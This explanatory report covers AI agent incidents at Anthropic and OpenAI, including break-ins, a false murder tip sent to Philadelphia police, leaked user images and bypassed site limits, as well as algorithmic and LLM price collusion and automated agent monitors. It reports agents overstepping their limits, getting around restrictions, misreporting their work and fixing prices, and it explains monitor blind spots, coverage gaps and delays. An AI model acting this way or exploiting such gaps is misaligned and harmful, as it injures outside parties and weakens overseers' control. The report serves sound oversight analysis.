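Anthropic then searched much more widely, starting with roughly 481 million transcripts, according to an assessment it published on 9 September. These included all transcripts from the team that probes its models for dangerous abilities, many tests unrelated to security, training environments, and the logs of helper agents that other agents had started. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four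 known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

The first stage therefore escalated 1.9% of the transcripts. Addresses have a fixed form, so a simple program can find them without a model reading every transcript. If a model's review cost ten cents per transcript, reviewing the flagged transcripts would cost $920,000, and reviewing all of them would cost $48 million. The second-stage review was probably still fairly shallow. METR's AI analysis of the Hugging Face attack cost about $300 per transcript, and at that price 9.2 million transcripts would cost nearly $2.8 billion.

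The filter also leaves people with less to check. If the second stage had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about 9,200 transcripts, which one person could check in nine months at ten minutes each. Without the first stage, it would wrongly flag 481,000, which would take forty years. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, or one in 69 million of the whole collection. If all seven passed the filter, they were one in 1.3 million of the transcripts that Claude reviewed, making them 52 times as common there.

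### What a search for addresses can miss

This kind of filter works well when the deviation almost always leaves the sign being searched for. Claude could not attack a real company over the internet without contacting an address outside the test network, and a log of its commands and their results would normally contain that address. The filter would flag the run regardless of why the model contacted that address, whether the machine was misconfigured or the model had forced its way out of the test network.

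A search of logs for contact with public addresses can miss deviation that stays inside the test network, such as an agent tampering with its own score. It might also have missed the notes that OpenAI's agents began leaving for one another in May, since they were in a package store on OpenAI's own network. A company can search only the records it holds. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found and reported a separate set of Claude incidents from tests it had run itself.

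The wide search found the four known incidents again, but this is only slightly reassuring. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still catch all four about one time in twenty. The four were also alike, since they all came from one partner's exercises that were online by mistake. The people who designed the search also already knew about them.

The search is least useful when internet access is part of the task. If a test has a model browse the web, nearly every transcript contains web addresses, so the first stage removes almost nothing. The second stage then has to identify which of many permitted visits went wrong. One such visit happened in July, and Anthropic appears to have found it only after publishing the results of the wide search.

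### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic sells to businesses and developers, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases that it considers milder than the break-ins. In some, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

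Anthropic had given Claude Haiku the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information about open homicide cases. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message Claude sent. Claude wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The site contained no description of the killer.

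Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to an account, give out personal data or make a destructive submission, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A monitor that checked the tip against this list would probably have allowed it, because whether a tip is destructive depends on whether it is true. To identify the tip as false, a monitor would have had to take into account that an AI model cannot have been on a street in Philadelphia, or detect that the page had no description to match.

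The date when Anthropic found the tip is less certain than the other dates. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), a blog post that links to the local television station 6abc, gives the date as 28 September and says Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs. That would be 72 days after the submission and 19 days after Anthropic published the results of the wide search. The search may not have covered this run, or Claude may have read the transcript in the second stage and passed over it because a message typed into a public form does not look like a break-in.

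Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had not known about it before then. They searched the website's records and found the tip marked as spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

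The police raised no alarm because the tip was labeled as spam, but they might not have raised one without the label. The message was a vague sighting of the kind any tip line must receive, and nothing in the quoted wording pointed to an AI system. A detective who read it might have spent time on it but would have had no reason to call Anthropic. The police had the text and Anthropic had the record of who wrote it, much as Hugging Face and OpenAI each had half of the evidence about the July breach.

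Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The company will keep access off until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This precaution has a serious drawback, because until then those evaluations cannot show how the models behave on the live web.

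### OpenAI's review of its agents' logs

OpenAI began searching its own logs after the Hugging Face breach and was still searching two months later. According to a Reuters report of 26 September, carried in The Jerusalem Post as *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a person briefed on the matter estimated that the company had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September. The number was still rising, and OpenAI expected the review to take months. It had already notified dozens of outside organisations.

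The day before, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had sent data from its training and testing systems to outside websites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, describes 53 instances in which agents had put ChatGPT users' images on image-hosting sites, at links that were not publicly listed. These users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train its models on their data. The hosting companies had removed most but not all of the images by the time of the disclosure. OpenAI did not know about the posting at the time, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026).

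This kind of deviation is even harder to detect than the Philadelphia tip, because no organisation receives an unlisted image and the person who uploaded it to ChatGPT has no reason to look for it on a hosting site. OpenAI also removes names, contact details and metadata from user data before training. This should make an image difficult to trace to anyone, but it presumably also makes it hard to find the people affected and tell them. OpenAI declined to tell Reuters whether the images showed real people or when its agents had posted them.

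In other cases, agents left spam-like messages on some websites. *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents also read US Census data with public keys and reposted data from the Securities and Exchange Commission. It also reports that OpenAI had paused training. In June, agents broke into an Australian government portal for health data. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a general inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he had told OpenAI's chief executive that this was unacceptable.

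OpenAI's two dozen incidents and Anthropic's four can't be compared directly, because the companies used different criteria. Anthropic looked for cases in which a model had reached the internet and done something about as serious as the known break-ins. OpenAI included agents "acting in undesirable ways", a much wider category with no clear limit. Anthropic's total also grew once it reported milder cases. The two companies may also have different numbers of agents with web access. A fair comparison would need the number of runs searched and a common scale of severity.

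Some discoveries came from outside OpenAI. Reuters counted more than 15 incidents that had become public since July through the company, outside researchers or Albanese. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions researchers who identified at least ten websites that OpenAI's agents had used but the company had not disclosed. Outsiders can find traces that agents leave on the open web without access to a company's logs, but they will miss cases that left no public trace.

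### How long the records went unread, and how serious the incidents were

The table sets out the known dates, all in 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By 9 September |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | 27 July |
| OpenAI agents in an Australian health data portal | June | August | 10 September |
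| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September, according to Novaknown | 7 October |
| ChatGPT users' images on hosting sites | OpenAI declined to say | By 25 September | Public disclosure on 25 September |

The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, also describes their complaint as being about months of silence. If the date of 28 September is right, Anthropic knew about the tip for only nine of the 81 days. It could not have told anyone during the other 72, because nobody there had read the transcript. The complaint is still fair, since the police have no reason to care how much of the delay came before Anthropic knew. But a rule requiring companies to report within a day of discovery would have brought the warning forward by only about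 a week, while faster detection could have brought it forward by more than two months.

The nine-day delay is harder to excuse than it may seem. In July, Anthropic told the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents, with a weekend in between. In October, it told the police two days before publishing its report. It may have needed the nine days to check the facts or to prepare notices to several agencies at once.

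Anthropic considers the cases in its October report "significantly less severe" than the earlier break-ins and writes that they had minimal real-world impact. The tip had minimal impact only because a spam filter caught it. The police judged the act by what it was aimed at, stating that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators". If the filter had let the message through, a rating based on outcomes would have been different, even though the model would have done the same thing. For early warning, it is more useful to ask what would happen if many copies did this on many websites.

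Anthropic also changed how it ranked its models' break-ins, from the damage they caused to what the behaviour revealed about the model. In July, it described the theft of data by Opus 4.7 as the most serious impact it had found. By September, it was most concerned about Mythos 5 and the PyPI package, even though it believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security firms checking new software. OpenAI still regards the Hugging Face breach as the worst of its incidents.

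### Why the explanation changed after the disclosure

On 30 July, a week after the search began, Anthropic wrote that its three incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its task and tools.) By this account, Claude attacked real systems because it had been misinformed and thought they were part of the exercise. On 31 August, Anthropic said that two faults in the models themselves had also played a part. In the September assessment, it called these faults biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm).

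The July account relied largely on Mythos 5's chain of thought, where the model wrote many times that it was in a simulation. For the September assessment, researchers tested whether the evidence supported that claim. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs pointed to a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly concluded this at only about 1% of its actions.

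The researchers also replayed the run from chosen points with altered evidence. In one test, they added signs that the internet was real just before Claude committed to uploading the package. Claude then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. When the researchers added a line plainly identifying the machine as live on the public internet, Claude never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

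In July, Anthropic was somewhat optimistic because its most recent model, the research model, had stopped as soon as it recognised that its target was real. When researchers replayed this situation too, the model continued its attack in most cases, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

These experiments have weaknesses. Another Claude model simulated the responses of outside systems in the longer replays, AI graders classified most of the results, and small changes in a question's wording changed the answers. Anthropic was also investigating its own product. Still, the replays are better evidence than the chain of thought alone, because they show what the model does when the facts change, without relying on its stated reasons. Anthropic did not find a single root cause in the model's training.

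Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test machines had been offline, and The Next Web treats the case mainly as a failure in the supply chain for AI tests. The internet connection explains how Claude could reach real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking one after recognising that it was real. Taking the test machines offline would prevent a repeat of these incidents, but a model with legitimate internet access would still have the same tendencies.

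Anthropic now says that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed, and that its wish to disclose quickly limited the analysis. But early disclosure lets victims change their passwords and prompts other companies to search their own records. Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI had published, and Reuters reports that Alphabet and Meta found similar behaviour after the same incident prompted them to search. If OpenAI had waited for a full explanation, the other companies would probably have searched later.

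A full explanation takes weeks of experiments. Anthropic's September assessment came 41 days after its first account of the break-ins. The UK institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed 80 days later. In the first week, a company has little evidence except the transcripts. The model's reasoning is the easiest part of them to read, but it is also the part most likely to mislead if the model has been rationalising.

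A company can avoid much of this by immediately publishing what happened and whom it affected, and leaving the cause open. In its July post, Anthropic warned that details might change but still argued for a cause. On 16 September, OpenAI adopted a disclosure framework under which it will lean towards publishing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". But two people familiar with OpenAI's investigation told Reuters that the work was locked down and that company lawyers were shaping it.

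## Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations

When AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems, the evidence was in transcripts that somebody could eventually read. Pricing software at German petrol stations probably cost drivers money without leaving such evidence. Each station's software did what any competitor might do, such as matching a price cut across the road. The harm became visible only when four economists compared local markets across the country. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that in areas with two or three stations, margins (the pump price minus tax and the wholesale cost of the fuel) rose only if every station had adopted the software.

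### Working out who had the software

Pricing software based on machine learning became widely available in Germany in 2017, according to trade publications. It uses rivals' prices, the station's sales and costs, and the weather, and usually sets prices without a person's approval. The vendors keep their customer lists secret, so the economists inferred from each station's prices whether and when it had adopted the software.

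In an earlier working paper version of their published article, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) tracked three measures at 16,027 stations: how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They tested each measure for a structural break, which is an abrupt shift at an unknown date. The test compares behaviour before and after every possible week and picks the week with the clearest difference. They classified a station as an adopter of a pricing algorithm if two measures broke within four weeks of each other. This gave 3,323 adopters, and more than half of their breaks fell in the spring or summer of 2017. Stations with a break in how often they changed prices went from about six changes a day to nine.

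In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the economists, summarised the version that the journal accepted. They list four measures, with reactions to oil prices and local weather replacing the size of price changes. The new measures again pointed to about 20% of stations.

Directly comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading, because adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competition. A simple regression in the working paper showed almost no effect on margins. The economists therefore used an instrumental variable, which makes adoption more likely but should not otherwise affect the outcome. They chose the share of a brand's other stations that had already adopted. A brand's headquarters can encourage a station to adopt by offering training and subsidies, but it is unlikely to base that policy on conditions at one station.

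### How much margins rose, and when

In the accepted version, adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by roughly 15% overall. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all had adopted than where none had. The working paper also reports results for duopolies, which it defines as postcodes with two stations. Where both stations adopted, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents a litre, from about 8.4 cents, and the pump price rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. Where only one adopted, neither the margin nor the price changed significantly.

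The size of the effect is uncertain. For duopolies where both stations adopted pricing algorithms, Assad and the other economists estimated it at 28% in the first version of their paper, in 2020, and at 38% in the 2021 version. MSI's notice for a talk by Ershov, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30% for markets of two or three stations. All three figures fall within the 95% confidence interval of the 2021 estimate, which runs from about 10% to 66%. The interval is wide because both stations appear to have adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 duopolies.

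The rise also took time. The table shows the working paper's estimates for duopolies after both stations had adopted.

| Time since both adopted | Change in margin, cents per litre | Change in the chance of matching a rival's cut within five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | +0.6, not statistically significant | +6 percentage points |
| 7 to 12 months | +1.2, borderline | +8 percentage points |
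| More than 12 months | +3.9 | +23 percentage points |

Assad and colleagues conclude that margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. The estimates are also consistent with a gradual rise that took a year to become large enough to detect statistically.

Early results can even be misleading. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that online retailers that began using automatic repricing tools cut their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%. But software companies had also developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a price to get rivals to follow, and these proved effective. Anyone who looked only at the initial price cuts would have concluded that the software was good for customers.

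### Why a price cut stops paying

In the proposed mechanism, the algorithms learn that a rival will match any price cut. Suppose two stations each sell 4,000 litres a day at a margin of 8 cents a litre, earning €320 each. One cuts its price by a cent and draws 1,000 litres a day from the other. It now earns 7 cents on 5,000 litres, or €350 a day. Once the rival matches the cut, each station sells 4,000 litres a day again but earns only €280. If the lower price lasts a day, the cut pays only if the rival takes at least nearly 14 hours to respond. The cut loses money almost from the start if the rival's software responds within five minutes.

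An algorithm that experiments with price cuts will therefore record lower profits each time and try cuts less often. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without contact or agreement because each expects the others to punish a cut. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, which the working paper cites, simple learning algorithms needed the equivalent of a year or more to reach this point, which fits the delay in Germany.

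The pricing records support the first half of this account fairly well. In duopolies where both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, they became much quicker to match price cuts but no quicker to follow increases. Some of the extra matching is a result of the method, since fast reactions helped to identify adopters, but that would not explain why stations responded faster only to cuts. The evidence that undercutting then stopped is less precise. In markets without adopters, the station that was usually more expensive undercut its rival on about 10% of days. The estimated fall after both stations adopted was 13 percentage points, which is larger than that 10% rate.

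### What each party could see

In a market with two stations, a station owner had the prices, sales and costs of only one. If both stations had adopted pricing software, the owner would have seen profits rise after buying it, as advertised, and a log full of matched price cuts, which look like strong competition. These records could not show what margins would have been if the other station had not adopted software too. Combining both stations' records would not have shown this either, because that requires a comparison with similar markets where only one station or neither had adopted it.

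The change would not have shown up in a national average either. The stations in those 100 or so duopolies made up just over 1% of the total, so an increase of 3.2 cents there would raise the average margin by about 0.04 cents. The economists therefore had to group the stations by market and by whether they had adopted a pricing algorithm.

A 2013 rule made this possible by requiring German stations to report every price change within a minute to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, a government body that passes the prices on to apps and navigation systems. The economists got their data from one of these providers, with prices by the minute for every station from 2016 to 2018. This kind of monitoring exposes no personal data.

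The government introduced the price-reporting rule to help drivers find cheap fuel and to increase competition, but the same feed also lets every rival see a price cut almost at once. This helps sellers who collude, because tacit collusion depends on seeing cuts quickly. Giving the minute-by-minute data only to the authority would take away this advantage, but drivers could no longer use the data to compare prices.

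The software vendors were probably best placed to notice early. They knew which stations used their software and when each had started, and the prices were public. But they sold the software as a way to raise margins, so they had little reason to look for harm from higher margins. The first version of the study appeared about three years after the software spread and roughly two years after margins had clearly risen. Faster matching was statistically clear in the first six months, so an authority that knew the adoption dates could have had a warning well before the main rise.

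### Could the study be wrong?

The least reliable step is inferring which stations adopted the algorithms. If a station's three measures each broke once, at unrelated times over the three years, two of the breaks would fall within four weeks of each other about 16% of the time. Some of the 3,323 stations counted as adopters therefore probably qualified by coincidence. Chance alone would not explain why so many of the breaks fall in the middle of 2017, but some other change in the industry at that time might.

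The economists chose their measures to capture the effects promised by a2i Systems, a Danish vendor, but a2i told them that it had never been active in Germany. A German trade magazine, however, stated in December 2017 that a2i's software had been available there since the summer, and Harrington (2024) writes that it "was widely adopted" there. Other vendors had German customers, so the study does not depend on a2i, but nobody has checked the list of adopters against sales records.

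A station without a pricing algorithm might also look like an adopter because it was reacting to a rival that had one. If this happened often, most duopolies with any adopter should appear to have two, but the economists found 390 that never had more than one adopter. The results also held when they dropped about 30 duopolies where both stations seemed to adopt in the same month.

The rise in margins might have causes other than collusion. Software that forecasts demand better could raise margins without affecting competition. Stations with no local rival should then benefit too, but the working paper found no significant change in their average margins. This evidence is limited, because the estimate is imprecise and does not differ clearly from the estimate for stations with rivals. The contrast between duopolies with one adopter and those with two is more convincing evidence of collusion.

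*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) offers another explanation, a model in which simple software that responds automatically to rivals can raise prices even when every firm competes. The effect should be largest when one firm has much better technology than the other, yet German duopolies with a single adopter showed no price increase. Two competing stations may also have bought software from the same vendor, and that software might have coordinated their prices, but public price data cannot show whether this happened.

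High prices alone are poor evidence that an algorithm has learned to collude. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two firms that each maximise only today's profit and estimate demand from past sales. Their prices repeatedly climb to collusive levels and fall back, although neither firm punishes the other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) overstates the evidence when it says the German results "strongly suggest" learned collusion. The results are good evidence that margins rose where all the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Learned collusion is the most plausible explanation, but nobody has examined the algorithms themselves.

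### Language models as pricing agents

When the pricing agents are language models, researchers can run the market themselves and read the agents' reasoning. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and kept notes for the next round. The agents could not exchange messages. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

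Prices settled above the competitive level in this experiment too. The wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first brought the two firms' combined profits close to what a monopolist would earn. The main results also hold with GPT-5.2, according to a later version of the paper.

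A monitor reading the agents' notes would have found few warning signs. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and most of those expressed a wish to avoid one, which is ordinary business advice. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the experiment and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

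These agents also needed no long training period. At nine price changes a day, 300 rounds would take about a month. German margins did not clearly rise for a year. If language models behaved this way in a real market, most of that delay would disappear, leaving much less time for an early warning.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most research on algorithmic collusion covers markets with two sellers that run the same algorithm. More sellers make collusion harder. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents built on a DeepSeek model took an average of 195 rounds to reach sustained collusion and four took 542, while five did not reach it within 1,000 rounds. This is only partly reassuring for petrol, because German postcodes that have stations average fewer than three.

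The way a firm connects a model to its market can also affect prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the cheapest seller wins every customer. Agents that set a price each round from the full history, including rivals' prices, could keep prices high. When agents instead received summaries and revised their pricing plan every 25 rounds, their prices moved towards the competitive level when they faced copies of themselves. An auditor who checks only the model and its instructions could therefore approve an agent that keeps prices high once it is in use.

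Replacing an agent is not a reliable remedy for collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a small pilot that used GPT-6-Luna in the market designed by Fish and colleagues, where collusion formed in three of five runs. When the researchers replaced one agent with a fresh copy, prices left the collusive range in most of the following rounds, but they did so by rising above the level a monopolist would choose.

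### Is it misalignment if every seller is satisfied?

Misalignment depends on what a system's developers or users intended, so the petrol software was probably not misaligned. Station owners wanted higher profits and got them. They may not have known that the software achieved this by matching every price cut, but they are unlikely to have objected, and one Belgian vendor, Kantify, advertised that its software avoids price wars. Drivers lost out, but they were neither developers nor users of the software.

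*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) uses a broader test, under which AI agents collude when they cooperate "in an undesired manner". The petrol stations' algorithms meet this test if "undesired" covers what the public doesn't want. A monitor that compares the software with its owner's instructions would find nothing wrong at any station, so detection requires measuring the effect on customers.

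The answer changes when an agent breaks the law to carry out a lawful instruction. Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run simulated businesses, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the model later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model's successor, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

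NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* groups the cartels with "rationalization patterns" in the model's behaviour, which resemble the biased reasoning that Anthropic identified in the models behind its break-ins. A firm that asks an agent to maximise profit does not normally mean it to form a cartel, so forming one is misalignment even if the firm welcomes the profits. Such a cartel is also easier to detect than tacit collusion, because an agent that proposes a price to a rival leaves a message that a monitor can read.

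Tacit collusion leaves no such message, and in most countries firms can legally adopt pricing software independently, even if prices rise as a result. An authority that noticed the German pattern in 2018 might therefore have had no power to stop it. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities take a census of pricing software and test algorithms against simulated rivals before firms use them. Such a test could reveal, before any customer has paid more, that an algorithm punishes price cuts. But the experiments show that the result depends on the rivals and on the information the algorithm receives, so the simulation would have to resemble the market where the firm plans to use the algorithm.

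## Automated monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions

An agent built on a language model leaves a transcript of its reasoning and actions, which a second language model can read far faster than a person can. OpenAI and Anthropic run such monitors on their internal agents, and OpenAI has extended one to its customers. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a research summary from the AI policy institute GovAI, they are the only two companies known to have published information about reviewing their internal agents this way.

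### From a transcript to a stopped run

OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to its highest reasoning effort. The model reads the full record of a session, including every message, the agent's chain of thought, and each tool call with its result. It checks whether the agent's actions matched what the user intended and whether any of them broke the company's security or compliance rules. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, it assigns a category and a severity level. Sessions that look serious go to the teams responsible for safety oversight and security incidents. Shapiro (2026) describes this process in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, drawing on an account that OpenAI published in March.

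A monitor needs a description of the agent's task. Scanning a company's network is a serious deviation if the user asked for a spreadsheet, but ordinary work if the user asked for a security test. Anthropic therefore asks outside firms that test its unreleased models to give their monitors the scope of each exercise. If a run goes beyond that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

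In Anthropic's pipeline for reviewing transcripts, one model flags suspicious activity, a second stage filters out false alarms, and about 50 runs a week reach researchers. These details come from ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of a 186-page company document.

In March, OpenAI's monitor could raise an alert but could not stop a run. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set rules for responding to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

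The pause rule makes pausing a run, rather than continuing it, the default after an alert. On 27 June, the on-call staff advised that the ExploitGym run did not need to stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to let the run continue. On 19 July, responders took five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping runs. A strict 30-minute limit would have cut that delay by about five hours.

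The 30-minute target does not include the time before the monitor starts reading a session. Tarre reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) that OpenAI's coding monitor reviewed sessions after they ended. That delay matters little for a ten-minute session, but the runs in which Claude models broke into real companies involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. If a monitor had waited for the longest run to end, it could have reported a deviation from the first hour more than 33 hours after it happened and still met the target.

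### Reviewing afterwards or blocking beforehand

A monitor that must approve each action before it happens avoids this delay. In August 2026, Anthropic described a new classifier (a model that sorts activity into categories) that watches its test environments in real time. If a model aggressively probes the environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic would have learned about the malicious PyPI package within days instead of months if it had reviewed transcripts promptly, but blocking could have stopped the upload.

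Blocking actions takes more computation than reviewing a finished transcript because the monitor has to judge each action in context. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions and each adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript. A monitor that reads the finished transcript once reads 200,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads everything so far before each action reads about 20 million, a hundred times as many. Reusing earlier computation reduces the work, but the agent still has to wait for each check. At two seconds per check, 200 checks add nearly seven minutes.

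Companies therefore limit which actions they check. Claude Code's auto mode blocks actions it classifies as dangerous, but doesn't check actions that an explicit rule already allows. The auto-review mode in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, checks only tool calls that need elevated permissions.

A false alarm also does more harm when the monitor blocks actions. If the monitor only flags a harmless transcript for review the next morning, the company loses ten minutes of a reviewer's time and the user notices nothing. A blocking monitor that makes the same mistake interrupts the user's work. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per action, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 18% in a run of 200 actions and 86% in a run of 2,000. If the monitor ended the task at the first flag, few long tasks would finish.

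Auto mode responds more mildly, denying only the single action, telling the agent why and letting it choose another. A false alarm then does little harm, but a misaligned agent gets another try. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with auto mode on, the model often tried something similar after a block, and auto mode blocked that too. After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user what to do.

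Blocking is probably worthwhile mainly for irreversible actions, such as deleting data or sending it to a stranger. OpenAI plans to add it for such cases, according to Shapiro. The company expects review after the fact to be more useful against slow threats such as research sabotage, where catching an early step can prevent most of the damage.

### Five months of alerts at OpenAI

Over roughly five months, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions by internal coding agents. About 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate alert and went to people for review, though many came from staff deliberately testing the system. None triggered the highest alert level, which Shapiro describes as reserved for rare cases such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues a hidden aim.

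If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the monitor escalated one session in 30,000, or about seven a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take little more than an hour a day.

The number is small partly because of where OpenAI set the threshold. OpenAI describes three kinds of misbehaviour as common, meaning less than 1% of traffic: getting around restrictions, misreporting what the agent had done, and presenting doubtful results as settled. One per cent of 30 million is 300,000, so there may have been hundreds of minor deviations for every session that a person read.

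One alert flagged a session in which an agent that had been denied access tried several ways to avoid detection before it found a permitted solution. The developer's instructions had accidentally encouraged this, so OpenAI rewrote them, and such cases became less frequent but did not stop. In another session, an automated loop kept asking a model for the time until the model began replying with its own instructions, some of them destructive. OpenAI attributed this to confusion rather than deliberate manipulation.

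None of these figures measures the monitor's recall. The number of alerts includes real deviations and false alarms, but not the deviations the monitor missed. OpenAI's main evidence about misses is that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose there were 1,000 serious deviations, of which 50 were obvious, and the monitor caught all the obvious ones but only a tenth of the others. It would have flagged every case that employees reported, but its recall would be 14.5%.

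The lack of top-level alerts is also hard to interpret. A monitor that recognises half of all scheming would miss all four of four cases about 6% of the time. If it recognises only a tenth, it would miss all 28 of 28 cases about 5% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet say with confidence how much the monitor misses in real traffic. It has run one controlled test, in which an agent tried to slip sabotage into changes to OpenAI's code. The monitor performed perfectly, but OpenAI considers the test unrealistically easy in many ways.

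The monitor covered more than 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and the traffic it missed came mainly from custom or local setups. OpenAI says that its monitoring had historically focused on coding rather than research workloads, so this coverage did not reveal what the ExploitGym agents were doing in July.

### How much Anthropic examines

GovAI recommends that companies report coverage separately for each type of use. Anthropic's August report does this for the company's internal traffic, and ai.rud.is lists the rates.

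| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | 100% |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

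According to ai.rud.is, the security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of agents built on its leading models.

Another incident happened entirely outside monitoring. An employee whose AI use left no log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out from the missing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

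A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers that block dangerous biology requests were not running on traffic from the outside workers who rate its models. This traffic included about 133 million exchanges from roughly 50,000 people. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of their flags, so there were no flags to review. Anthropic searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

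These classifiers look for misuse by people, but a misalignment monitor could fail in the same way. One remedy is to regularly send a monitor known bad examples and check that it flags them. OpenAI is adding automated probes that test whether its controls work as intended.

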